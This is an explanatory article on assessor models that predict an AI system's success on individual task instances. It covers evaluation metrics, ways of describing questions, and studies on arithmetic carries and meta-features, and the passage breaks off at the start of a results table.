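# Describing Task Instances by Demand and Difficulty to Predict AI Failures

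## What is an assessor, and how is its skill measured?

An assessor is a separate model that estimates how likely an AI system is to succeed on a particular task before the system attempts it. Researchers call the AI system the "subject system" and each question or task an "instance". The assessor outputs the probability that the system will succeed on that instance, written P(success | system, instance). A company could use these estimates to send each request to the cheapest model that will probably handle it, or to a person when no model looks likely to succeed.

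Most of the recent work concerns large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, but the idea also applies to other AI systems. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) gives the example of an assessor that predicts the safety outcome of a specific journey by a self-driving car. Success or failure is the simplest measure for an assessor to predict, but the paper also includes other measures of quality, from squared error to toxicity.

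*Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, 2022) argued that many of the problems people attribute to the limits of AI come from poor assessment of its behaviour. Evaluators usually report an aggregate score, which doesn't show how a system with a profile π will behave in a new situation μ. The paper proposed estimating this with a separate model, the assessor, written R̂(r | π, μ), where r is the result. The title plays on the rule that nobody should train a model on the questions that will later test it. An assessor does train on test questions, but it learns from another model's marks on them. The rule still applies to that other model, the subject system. If the subject system trained on the same instances, its marks partly reflect memory, and an assessor fitted to them will be too optimistic about new instances. The paper proposed that every deployed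 AI system should come with its own assessor.

### What a benchmark average leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a system's performance on it is usually summarized as the percentage it answers correctly. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), a study in *Nature*, supplies much of the direct evidence on assessors. It gives the example of the model DeepSeek-R1, which scores 79.8% on questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. Anyone who uses that score as a forecast must give the easiest and hardest questions the same 79.8% chance of being answered correctly.

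Using a separate average for each benchmark improves predictions a little. In the same study, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered 98.9% of questions correctly on a date arithmetic benchmark and 27.2% on a chemistry benchmark, so a question's source is some guide to whether the model will answer it correctly. But the averages cannot show which questions within a benchmark the model is more likely to get right, and they give no prediction for a question from outside these benchmarks.

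### From test results to predictions

Building an assessor starts with collecting instances. Zhou and colleagues sampled up to 500 instances from each of 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, for a total of 21,996. They then removed instances with doubtful answer keys, ambiguous wording or other faults, which left 16,108.

The next step is to run the subject system and grade its responses. The study ran 15 LLMs from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The most accurate, OpenAI's o1, was a December 2024 build, so the results describe systems well behind the current ones. Two LLMs, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, graded each response from 1 (surely incorrect) to 5 (surely correct), using the question, the response and the correct answer. A mean grade below 3 counted as a failure. In a manual check of 100 gradings, 98% were correct. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 subjects, so it graded its own responses. The second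 grader and the manual check reduce this concern but do not remove it.

One filter removed about 12% of instances because the two graders did not both reach the same reasonably confident verdict on GPT-4o's answer. The paper acknowledges that this may bias the selection. The remaining questions are ones that LLMs can mark with some confidence, so the results may not extend to the many real tasks that LLMs cannot mark this way.

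Somebody, or some program, must then turn each instance into a description that the assessor can take as input. With descriptions and grades in hand, fitting the assessor is an ordinary classification problem. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, write it as choosing the parameters φ that minimise

Σᵢ ℓ( h_φ( f(pᵢ) ), zᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the text of instance i, f(pᵢ) is its description, and zᵢ is 1 if the subject system succeeded and 0 if it failed. The classifier h_φ turns a description into a probability, the loss ℓ penalises probabilities far from the actual result, and the sum runs over the training instances. The researchers split the graded instances into three non-overlapping parts: one to fit φ, one to choose the classifier's settings, and one to measure the finished assessor. For a new instance, they compute its description and apply the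 fitted classifier without running the subject system.

The classifier can be quite simple. For numerical descriptions, Zhou and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the estimates of a collection of decision trees. Each tree splits instances by a series of thresholds, such as whether the reasoning level is above 3 or the text exceeds a certain length. For raw text, they adapted a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B.

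An assessor built this way works for only one subject system, and a new version of that system needs a new set of graded results. This gets expensive when developers replace their models every few months. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore tried a generic assessor, which receives both the description and the system's successes and failures on a small set of reference instances. A new system then needs graded results only on the reference instances. On instances like those in training, the generic assessor did about as well as assessors fitted to a single system with far more data. On unfamiliar instances, every method did worse and none was clearly best.

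### Confidence, graders and assessors

A language model can also estimate confidence in its own answer, for instance through the probabilities it assigns to its words. Zhou and colleagues point out that this requires running the model and, in many cases, at least partial access to its internals, which customers of a commercial service may not have. The model's own confidence also does not seem to be more accurate than an assessor's predictions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues cite earlier work on over 100 tasks from the BIG-bench collection in which assessors outperformed the subject systems' own confidence. An outside auditor can also build an assessor without relying on the confidence that the developer's model reports.

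Unlike an assessor, a grader marks a response after the model has produced it, usually by comparing it with the correct answer. In real use the correct answer is not available because, as Pacchiardi and colleagues observe, anyone who had it would not need to ask the model. Some verifiers check a response without an answer key, but they also need the response first. An assessor still depends on a grader, which produces the zᵢ in the formula above. The assessor therefore predicts whether the grader will mark the response as correct, and any systematic error in the marking passes into the predictions.

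### Five ways to describe one question

Assessors differ most in their choice of f, the description. An example question is "A clinic sees its first patient at 08:15 and another every 25 minutes after that. When does it see the seventh?" (The answer is 10:45.) An assessor could receive any of the following descriptions of this question. The values are invented, except for the counts in the third row.

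| Description | What the assessor receives |
|---|---|
| Raw text | The two sentences as they stand |
| Embedding, a list of numbers that a language-processing method produces to represent a text | (0.12, −0.48, 0.05, …), often hundreds of numbers long |
| Meta-features, measured or annotated properties of the instance | 21 words; 2 figures in digits; 0 negations; 3 steps of arithmetic |
| Difficulty score, a single number for how hard the instance is | 0.15, the share of adults who get it wrong |
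| Demand profile, the levels of various abilities that the instance requires | Quantitative reasoning 2; logical reasoning 1; knowledge of natural sciences 0; and so on |

The demand profile in the study by Zhou and colleagues has 18 such levels, each from 0 to 5+, plus a number from 0 to 100 for how hard the answer is to guess. An annotator, either a person or a language model, assigns the levels by following a written rubric.

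Further down the table, the numbers are easier for people to interpret but retain less of the original question. Raw text omits nothing, so an assessor can also learn to rely on the word "clinic" if the AI happened to do badly on questions about clinics in the training data. An assessor given only a difficulty score cannot distinguish this question from a spelling question that the same share of adults get wrong. An assessor given a demand profile makes the same prediction for two questions on different subjects if their demand levels match. Whether losing this information helps or hurts prediction depends on how much the new instances differ from those in the training data.

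### Ranking and calibration

Two numbers summarise how good an assessor's predictions are. The first is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the assessor gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen instance where the subject system succeeded than to one where it failed, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means the assessor tends to rank failures above successes.

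The second is the expected calibration error (ECE), which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from actual success rates, with zero being a perfect score. If an assessor gives a 70% chance of success to each of a large group of instances, the subject system should succeed on about 70% of them. Zhou and colleagues sort the predictions into ten bins of equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2, and so on), take the gap between the average prediction and the actual success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

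Six invented instances illustrate the arithmetic. The subject system succeeds on three of them. Assessors A and B each make predictions, and the last column gives the system's average accuracy as the prediction for every instance.

| Instance | Result | Assessor A | Assessor B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 2 | failure | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 3 | success | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
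| 4 | success | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 5 | failure | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 6 | failure | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| **ECE** | | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

Three successes and three failures make nine success-failure pairs. Assessor A orders seven of them correctly, so its AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. It gets the other two wrong because it gives instance 2, a failure, a higher estimate than instances 3 and 4, which are successes. For the ECE, its predictions fall into two bins, each holding half of them. The upper bin has an average prediction of 0.657 and a success rate of 2/3, a gap of 0.010. The lower bin has an average prediction of 0.340 and a success rate of 1/3, a gap of 0.007. The ECE is the average of these two gaps, about 0.008.

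Assessor B ranks every success above every failure, so its AUROC is perfect, but its probabilities are far too high on average. All six predictions fall in the top bin and average 0.947, while the system succeeds only half the time, which gives an ECE of 0.447. Someone who let the system proceed whenever the estimate exceeded 90% would let through all three failures.

Average accuracy, in the last column, has the opposite fault. It gives all six instances the same estimate, so all nine pairs are ties, each worth half, and 4.5/9 is 0.5. Its ECE is zero because the system does succeed on half of these instances, which is why a low ECE means little by itself. Average accuracy is also harder to fix than Assessor B. With some fresh graded results, an engineer can scale down Assessor B's estimates without changing their order, but rescaling six identical estimates leaves them identical.

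Less extreme cases of this occur in practice. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the *Nature* study, reports two assessors with almost the same AUROC on familiar tasks but different ECEs. The one that used demand profiles had an AUROC of 0.839 and an ECE of 0.011, while the one that used the raw text had an AUROC of 0.840 and an ECE of 0.043. These figures are averages over the 15 subject systems, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

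Even an ideal assessor would usually have an AUROC below 1, because many LLMs generate text partly at random. If a system answers a question correctly on seven runs out of ten, the right prediction is 0.7, whether or not the recorded answer was correct.

### Familiar questions, new tasks, new benchmarks

Both measures depend heavily on which instances the researchers hold out for testing. Zhou and colleagues test in three ways. In the in-distribution test, they divide all the instances into ten parts, fit the assessor on nine, predict the tenth, and repeat until they have predicted every part. Every test question then has similar questions in the training data. In the new-task test they hold out whole tasks, and in the new-benchmark test they hold out whole benchmarks.

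An assessor can do well on the first test just by recognising a question's subject. GPT-4o scored 98.9% on date arithmetic and 27.2% on chemistry, so an assessor that had only learned to tell the two apart would get a respectable AUROC on the pooled questions. Holding out a single task from training removes only part of this shortcut. The chemistry benchmark covers both the names of molecules and the products of reactions, and an assessor tested on reactions could still have trained on naming questions, which have much the same vocabulary and were phrased by the same authors. Holding out the whole benchmark removes those cues too, so the assessor has to rely on patterns that carry over from other subjects. In the study, all the assessors did worse on this test, by very different amounts.

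Of the three tests, the new-benchmark test is the most informative about deployment, because users' requests don't come from the benchmarks used to train the assessor. It probably still overestimates the assessor's skill in deployment. Zhou and colleagues selected the held-out benchmarks by the same criteria as the training benchmarks: tasks had to have an objectively correct answer, could not require writing long passages, and could not have several valid answers. Users' requests don't have to meet these criteria.

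## What can an assessor learn from the text itself?

The easiest way to describe a question is to use its own wording, which requires no annotation. A program must first convert the text into numbers for the classifier, however, and this conversion limits what the assessor can learn. Whichever conversion method is used, the assessor can learn what a question is about far more easily than what makes it hard.

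### From words to numbers

The oldest method counts words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so the 1-grams of a question are its individual words. In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried describing each prompt (the text a model receives) by how often each word occurs in it relative to all the training prompts. In the question about the clinic's seventh patient, "clinic" would get a high weight and "the" a low one. Counting single words ignores their order, so "Ana is taller than Ben" and "Ben is taller than Ana" get the same description. Longer n-grams restore some of the order, but most long runs of words occur only once in the training data, so the assessor can learn little from them.

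Word counts also treat "doctor" and "physician" as unrelated. Word2vec, a method from 2013, deals with this by giving each word a vector (a list of numbers) based on the words that tend to appear near it, so words used in similar ways get similar vectors. FastText builds its vectors partly from pieces of words, which helps with rare words. Pacchiardi and colleagues tried both, and described a prompt of n words by the average of its word vectors:

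f(p) = (1/n) Σₖ v(wₖ)

Here v(wₖ) is the vector of the k-th word. The average still does not reflect word order or text length. For example, writing the same question twice leaves the average unchanged. GloVe, the word-vector method that Zhou and colleagues used in the *Nature* study, works in much the same way.

A modern sentence embedding is a list of numbers produced by a language model that processes the whole text at once, so it can reflect word order and context. Pacchiardi and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which turns any text into 3,072 numbers. OpenAI trained it so that users can drop the later numbers and still have a usable embedding. The assessors stopped improving on familiar questions at about 1,024 numbers, so the researchers used only the first 1,024 in their main experiments.

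The last method, fine-tuning, does not use a fixed embedding. An engineer takes a small language model, replaces the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a probability of success, and continues training it on graded questions. Zhou and colleagues adapted LLaMA-3.1-8B this way. An embedding model is usually frozen, so the assessor can use only the information already in the embedding. Fine-tuning can change the model's internal representation of the question to suit the prediction. However, a model with eight billion adjustable parameters can also fit accidental patterns in a few thousand graded questions.

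### Rejecting a question before running the model

The first assessor for language models used a much cruder description. *Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022) studied data wrangling, which means putting messy spreadsheet entries into a standard format. In a typical instance, the model sees a few solved examples in the prompt (called "shots") and must then rewrite a date in a different format. The 119 tasks covered dates, emails, names, phone numbers and similar data. The researchers combined 146,000 results from four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 86,000 results from 22 Google models, the largest of which had 128 billion parameters.

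A simple pattern-matching program recorded 54 yes-or-no properties of each input and output in the prompt, such as whether it contained a digit or started with a lower-case letter. A prompt with two solved examples had five such pieces of text, and therefore 270 properties. The assessor, a random forest of 100 trees, received these properties along with facts about the subject system, such as its number of parameters.

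The researchers kept all the results for an instance on the same side of the split between training and test data. The same date question appeared many times, with different models and different numbers of examples. If one model's result had been in the training data and another's in the test data, the assessor could have scored well by memorizing the question.

The table compares the assessor with GPT-3's own confidence, measured by the probability the model gave to its answer. It includes the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 or 0). Lower scores are better.

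| GPT-3 version (parameters) | Accuracy | AUROC, assessor | AUROC, own confidence | Brier, assessor | Brier, own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (350 million) | 0.524 | 0.901 | 0.908 | 0.144 | 0.122 |
| Babbage (1.3 billion) | 0.580 | 0.914 | 0.920 | 0.141 | 0.116 |
| Curie (6.7 billion) | 0.625 | 0.918 | 0.934 | 0.130 | 0.108 |
| Davinci (175 billion) | 0.689 | 0.917 | 0.944 | 0.125 | 0.096 |
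| All four pooled | 0.604 | 0.916 | 0.929 | 0.135 | 0.110 |

The assessor predicted almost as well as the model's own confidence, without running the model. It was slightly worse in every row, and the gap in AUROC was largest for Davinci. Calibration, which rescaling can often improve, accounts for 0.019 of the 0.025 pooled difference in Brier score.

The researchers then tried rejecting every question that the assessor gave GPT-3 less than a 1% chance of answering correctly. This removed 5,340 questions, about 22% of the total. GPT-3 had failed 5,114 of them, which was 46% of all its failures, and had answered only the other 226 correctly. The forest makes about 1,450 numerical comparisons per prediction, which is negligible computation compared with running a large language model once.

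The filter is good for saving money but less good for safety, because GPT-3 still failed about 31% of the questions that passed it, down from about 45% before filtering. The assessor also underestimated GPT-3 on the rejected questions. It gave each one less than a 1% chance of being answered correctly, but GPT-3 answered 4.2% of them correctly.

The mix of prompts also contributes to an AUROC above 0.9. GPT-3 Davinci got 56% of data-wrangling questions right with one solved example in the prompt, 68% with four and almost 90% with ten, so the number of examples is enough to make a fair forecast without looking at the question. Removing that number from the assessor's inputs made little difference, but Zhou and colleagues point out that the assessor could still infer it from how many of the text properties were filled in. Removing both the system's identity and its number of parameters had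 a larger effect, lowering the AUROC from about 0.91 to about 0.87. All of these figures are for held-out instances of the same kinds of task, and many of the 54 properties would have little meaning outside spreadsheets.

Schellaert and colleagues extended the idea beyond spreadsheets in their 2024 BIG-bench study, where assessors were better predictors than the subject systems' own confidence. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues report that the approach also worked across model sizes. GPT-3's narrow win on data wrangling may therefore be an exception, since GPT-3 is relatively well calibrated on that task, according to the 2022 paper.

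*How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) also studies BIG-bench, but it predicts the result of a whole experiment from the model family, number of parameters, task and number of examples in the prompt. Such a forecast can help a developer choose a model, but it gives every question in a task the same estimate.

### Scoring a model together with its assessor

The 1% rule sets a probability, which then determines the error rate. A hospital or a bank would more likely start from an error rate it can tolerate and ask how many requests it must reject to stay within it. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around that question. It ranks pairs of one language model and one assessor by the share of questions each pair must reject at different levels of tolerated error. The baseline experiments cover 492 pairs, combining 41 language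 models with four ways of embedding the text and three kinds of classifier.

An invented example shows why a model's accuracy and its assessor's ranking both matter. Model X answers 90% of questions correctly, but its assessor ranks the questions at random. Model Y answers only 70% correctly, but its assessor ranks every success above every failure. A user who can tolerate 5% errors cannot rely on X, because any set of questions its assessor picks will contain about 10% failures. With Y, the user can accept answers to the top-ranked 74% of questions, because 70 correct answers out of 74 is an error rate of about 5%. If the user can tolerate 10% errors, X is the better choice, because they can accept all its answers but would still have to reject about 22% of Y's.

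Unlike AUROC, this score reflects how often the model succeeds, which brings it closer to what a user cares about but makes it a poor measure of the description alone. A pair's score can improve because the assessor has become better at spotting failures or because the model fails less often. To compare two embeddings fairly, a researcher has to hold the language model and the classifier fixed.

### A hundred results in place of thousands

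An embedding describes the question and contains nothing about the system that will answer it. An assessor meant for many systems needs a description of the system too, and developers of commercial models often keep the number of parameters and the training data secret. The generic assessor in *100 instances is all you need* therefore relies on the results of a system m on about 100 reference instances, which Pacchiardi and colleagues write as a list of ones and zeros, g(m). It minimises

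Σⱼ Σᵢ ℓ( h_φ( g(mⱼ), f(pᵢ) ), zⱼᵢ )

The sum now runs over both earlier systems j and training instances i, and zⱼᵢ is 1 if system j succeeded on instance i. In the larger of the paper's two collections, an assessor built for one new system would instead have needed that system's results on 26,270 instances, including those used to choose the classifier.

The researchers also tried replacing the question's embedding with 100 similarities, one for each reference instance. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. If a new question is close to reference questions 12 and 40, for example, and the system failed both, the assessor can predict that it will probably fail the new one too. The best set-up used similarities for seven of the nine ways the researchers split the data.

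Choosing the reference questions at random worked about as well as either of the two other methods tested in the paper. One method grouped similar questions and took one from each group. The other used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying patterns. Anyone building an assessor can therefore skip both.

One of the two collections was a subset of HELM-Lite, an existing benchmark suite, with 4,285 instances and results for 30 language models. The other, KindsOfReasoning, contains 37,529 instances from 22 datasets, on which the researchers ran 14 OpenAI models. To make the test hard, they held out whole groups of systems. For KindsOfReasoning, they trained the assessor on results from older OpenAI models and tested it on four versions of GPT-4. For HELM-Lite, the held-out models came from Anthropic and Meta.

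On questions that resembled those in training, the generic assessor did almost as well as the dedicated one. It also nearly always matched or beat two simpler assessors, one that learned only from the new system's 100 reference results and one that learned only from the older systems' results. Combining the two sources was therefore worthwhile for such questions.

### What happened on unfamiliar questions

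To test on unfamiliar questions, the researchers held out whole groups of datasets. In KindsOfReasoning, they held out arithmetic, then causal reasoning, then a mixed group that included logical and spatial reasoning, then questions on world knowledge and common sense. In HELM-Lite, they held out mathematics, then law, then a group of common-sense, medical and general-knowledge questions.

On some splits, performance dropped so much that even the dedicated assessors did poorly. More training data did not reliably help. On some splits, an assessor given the system's results on only 100 reference instances beat the dedicated assessor, which was given the system's results on the full training set. Pacchiardi and colleagues suspect that the dedicated assessor overfitted, learning patterns specific to its training datasets. A separate check on KindsOfReasoning also suggests that a shortage of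 data was not the problem, because cutting the training set to 3,000 instances generally changed the results little.

The exception was the arithmetic split, where the smaller training set sometimes helped and sometimes hurt by a larger amount. This was also one of the few splits on which assessors kept some predictive power. But one generic assessor, which used a random set of reference questions, had an AUROC below 0.4 there, so it tended to rank failures above successes. Because such small changes to an assessor can reverse its ranking, a good score on that split is weak evidence that the assessor has learned what makes arithmetic hard.

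On familiar questions, the OpenAI embeddings generally gave better predictions than word2vec, FastText or word counts, but on unfamiliar ones they often did worse than simpler methods such as word2vec. This may be because a more detailed embedding lets the assessor identify the source of each training question more precisely, and so rely on that source more heavily. In the paper's experiments with shortened embeddings, results on unfamiliar questions were erratic but tended to peak at a length of around 1,024 numbers, well above the shortest lengths. This gives little support to another possible explanation, that longer embeddings simply make overfitting more likely.

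The usual way of choosing a description can therefore mislead. Developers try several and keep the one that does best on a validation set, which normally comes from the same datasets as the training set. In this study, that procedure favoured the OpenAI embeddings, which were often worse for unfamiliar questions. The researchers suggest drawing the validation set from different datasets, which would at least expose the problem before deployment.

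The paper offers two explanations for the general decline. Either these embeddings do not reliably capture a general pattern of success and failure, or language models are too random to predict well. Randomness seems the weaker explanation. The researchers ran the OpenAI models at the setting that removes most of it, and any that remained would also affect familiar questions, on which the same kind of assessor did better.

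### When the topic does the work

A short calculation shows how far an assessor can get by recognising where a question comes from. Suppose the test set has equal numbers of questions from two benchmarks, and the subject system succeeds on a share a of the first and a smaller share b of the second. The assessor recognises the benchmark and gives every question its benchmark's average. It knows nothing else. Its AUROC is

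[ a(1 − b) + ½a(1 − a) + ½b(1 − b) ] / [ (a + b)(2 − a − b) ]

The denominator counts all pairs of a success and a failure. The first term in the numerator counts the pairs that the assessor ranks correctly, where the success is from the easier benchmark and the failure is from the harder one. The other two terms count the tied pairs within each benchmark.

With GPT-4o's success rates of 98.9% on date arithmetic and 27.2% on chemistry, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.88. That is higher than the 0.84 that the fine-tuned LLaMA reached on familiar tasks in the *Nature* study, though that figure is an average over 15 systems and many more tasks. Yet within either benchmark, this assessor's AUROC is exactly 0.5. The AUROC across both benchmarks is lower when the two success rates are closer together, falling to 0.62 for rates of 80% and 60%.

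Embeddings make this shortcut easy to find. Developers usually train embedding models to place texts with related meanings close together, because embeddings are mainly used for search. "What is 7 × 8?" and "What is 7,316 × 8,492?" are closely related in meaning but very different in difficulty. Conversely, hard questions about tax law and knots may have nothing in common except that the system will fail both. The assessor's training doesn't correct for this, because the loss falls whenever the assessor uses a pattern that goes with success in the training data, even if the pattern doesn't hold elsewhere. Fine-tuning a language model on the raw text carries the same risk because it uses the same loss.

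The shortcut is sometimes useful. If a company's requests all come from four departments and the model is much worse at one department's questions, an assessor that recognises the department helps predict failures. It stops being useful when a fifth department starts sending requests, or when someone needs to know which questions from the difficult department the model can handle.

Two simple checks would show how much of an assessor's score comes from telling benchmarks apart. A researcher can give a second assessor only the benchmark's name and see how much the full text adds, or compute the AUROC within each benchmark separately. Holding out whole datasets, as Pacchiardi and colleagues did, is a stricter test, but an assessor can still benefit from differences between datasets when the held-out group contains several. For example, KindsOfReasoning has questions with two options and questions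 with 100. An assessor could predict more success on the two-option questions because they are easier to guess, even if its predictions did not reflect the reasoning they require.

There is some evidence that embeddings capture more than a question's topic. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Siska and others of language models' results on four benchmarks. In one of the four, questions with similar embeddings also tended to have similar patterns of success across models. These questions all come from the same benchmark, so recognising the benchmark cannot explain the result, but subtopics could. For example, a general-knowledge benchmark might contain questions on both algebra and history, and models may do better on one of them.

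### Using the system's own activations

All the descriptions so far come from outside the subject system, so two systems with different strengths get the same embedding of the same question. An alternative is to use the subject system's own activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. A language model works in layers, each of which produces a vector for every word or piece of a word. A researcher can run the model over the question alone, take the vector at the last word from layer l, written h_l(p), and fit a linear probe:

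P(success) = σ( w · h_l(p) + b )

The weights w and the constant b come from training on graded questions, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The probe is deliberately simple, so if it can predict success, the layer must already represent something related to success in an accessible form.

A probe is not quite an assessor in the sense used so far, because the model has to process the question first. But the model doesn't have to write an answer, which takes most of the compute for models that produce pages of reasoning. A probe also needs access to the model's internals, which limits its use for outside auditors.

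A model's activations could in principle reveal something that no external embedding can, such as whether the model has learned the fact needed to answer a question. But activations also represent the topic, so a probe can take the same shortcut as any other assessor and predict from the topic. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had language models predict their own success. In Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' summary, larger models did this more accurately and consistently across tasks but generalised poorly to unfamiliar ones, which gives some reason for caution about how well models can predict their own results. Another risk is that a researcher who fits a probe to every layer and keeps the best on familiar questions may select the layer that represents the topic most clearly.

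## What do measured features of a task add?

To keep an assessor from relying on a question's topic, an engineer can give it a few measured properties, called meta-features, instead of the question's wording. A program can compute some meta-features, such as length and readability, from any text. Others, such as the number of carries in an addition, require a task with a known structure. The rest, such as how much inference a question needs, require a person or a language model to read the question and judge.

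### Two sums that look alike

Sum A is the question "A warehouse holds 48,273 boxes and receives 31,629 more. How many boxes does it hold now?" The answer is 79,902. Sum B has the same wording, but the warehouse receives 33,514 boxes, so the answer is 81,787. The annotated values in the table are plausible, but no real model produced them.

| Source of the feature | Feature | Sum A | Sum B |
|---|---|---|---|
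| Any text | Words | 16 | 16 |
| Any text | Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Any text | Flesch-Kincaid grade | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Structure of addition | Digits in each number | 5 | 5 |
| Structure of addition | Carries | 2 | 1 |
| Structure of addition | Close carries | 3 | 0 |
| Annotation | Negations per sentence | 0 | 0 |
| Annotation | Words that refer back, such as "it", per sentence | 0.5 | 0.5 |

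The Flesch-Kincaid grade, a formula from 1975, estimates the US school grade a reader needs to have reached:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The value of 3.0 comes from counting each number as a one-syllable word. If the program instead counted the syllables in the numbers as read aloud, sum A would get a grade of 18.5. Neither value reflects how hard the addition is, because the formula was meant for prose. A parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, can add measures of syntax such as the number of clauses, but these are also the same for both sums.

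Only the carries distinguish the two sums. A close carry is a column that adds up to 9 or 10, including anything carried in from the right, so an error of one changes whether to carry. In sum A, the tens column adds up to 10, and the hundreds and thousands columns each add up to 9. No column of sum B adds up to 9 or 10.

For factual questions, the comparable structural feature is the number of hops, or separate facts a system has to link. "In which country was the architect of the Sydney Opera House born?" takes two hops, one to identify the architect and one to find his birthplace.

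### Counting the close carries

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave language models 100 additions at each length from 1 to 100 digits and told them to write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most errors involved either close carries or misalignment, in which the model in effect shifts one number sideways before adding. These two kinds made up 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all three.

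These percentages classify errors after the fact, so they don't show how well anyone could have predicted them. Misalignment is visible only in the answer. The number of close carries is known in advance, however, and the researchers propose a simple rule for it. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a sum with n close carries right with probability

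(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were 2%, for example, the model would get sum A right 94% of the time and a sum with 15 close carries right 74% of the time. To test the rule, Bie and colleagues took sums with exactly 15 close carries and looked at where the first carrying error occurred. The pattern was often close to the rule's prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B, although several models were less likely to err on the last close carry.

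*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found a related pattern in earlier work on smaller models. Mistral and Gemma models usually got the first digit of a three-digit sum right when the middle column alone determined the carry. They struggled with sums such as 256 + 142, where the middle column adds up to 9 and the carry depends on the last column.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) replaces the count of close carries with a continuous measure. The carry into a column depends on a "potential" Φ:

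Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the two digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is the whole-number part of Φ. For the carry into the hundreds column of sum A, Φ is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02, so the carry is 1, but a slight underestimate would make it 0. If the model's estimate of Φ has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and δ is the fractional part of Φ, then

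P(wrong carry) ≈ Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. With an invented σ of 0.02, the model would get this carry wrong 16% of the time. It would almost never miss the carry into the tens column, where Φ is 1.2. A feature this precise gives a forecast and also a possible reason for the failure.

### How far surface features get

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, described questions using 19 text features that can be measured for any question, including its length, its Flesch-Kincaid grade, whether it contains a negation or mathematical notation, how many answer options it offers, and whether it asks "what", "how" or "why". They fitted a separate logistic regression for each model on each benchmark. For comparison, they asked each model 20 times whether it could answer each question and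 used the share of yes answers as the model's confidence.

| Benchmark | Model | AUROC, 19 text features | AUROC, own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | Gemini Flash | 0.662 | 0.474 |
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | GPT-4o | 0.635 | 0.632 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | GPT-4o | 0.634 | 0.630 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.564 | 0.664 |
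| SciCode (scientific programming) | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| SQuAD, without its passages (general knowledge) | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.536 | 0.622 |
| SQuAD, without its passages (general knowledge) | GPT-4o | 0.502 | 0.731 |

The AUROCs are low, and each comes from a single benchmark, so telling benchmarks apart cannot inflate them. Even the highest, on LegalBench, may partly reflect recognising the type of task, because LegalBench combines many legal tasks with different formats. On the general-knowledge questions, the features were almost useless for predicting GPT-4o's failures, since the length and grammar of a question have little to do with whether a model knows the fact.

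### Asking a language model to annotate

Moros-Daval, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *Language Task Difficulty Prediction Through LLM-Annotated Meta-Features*, looked for features that would apply to any question but reflect more of what it requires. They chose eleven:

- uncertainty, from 0 to 10
- vocabulary, from 0 to 1, based on how rare the words are
- compositionality, the number of levels at which smaller meanings combine into larger ones
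- noise, the number of typos per character
- negation, expressions of time, expressions of space, modality (claims that something is necessary or possible), theory of mind (attributing thoughts to people), reasoning, and anaphora (words that refer back to others), all on open-ended scales from zero

The researchers split every question and its answer options into sentences and had GPT-4 rate each sentence separately on each feature. The prompt for each feature contained an instruction to act as an expert on linguistics, a definition of the feature, the scale, some rated examples, and the sentence to rate. The researchers moved any out-of-range value to the nearest end of the scale and averaged the results. This produced over 933,000 annotations for about 25,000 instances from 13 tasks in the BIG-bench and HELM collections.

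The outcome to predict was the share of subject models that failed an instance:

difficulty = 1 − (number of models that answered correctly) ÷ N

Most tasks had results from at least 32 models. The BIG-bench models had 2 million to 128 billion parameters, and the HELM models had 350 million to 540 billion. For each task, the researchers fitted a random forest to three quarters of the instances and tested it on the rest. They repeated this with seven traditional measures of readability and word variety. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than giving every instance the average difficulty, and negative for predictions worse than that.

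| Task | R², annotated features | R², readability measures |
|---|---|---|
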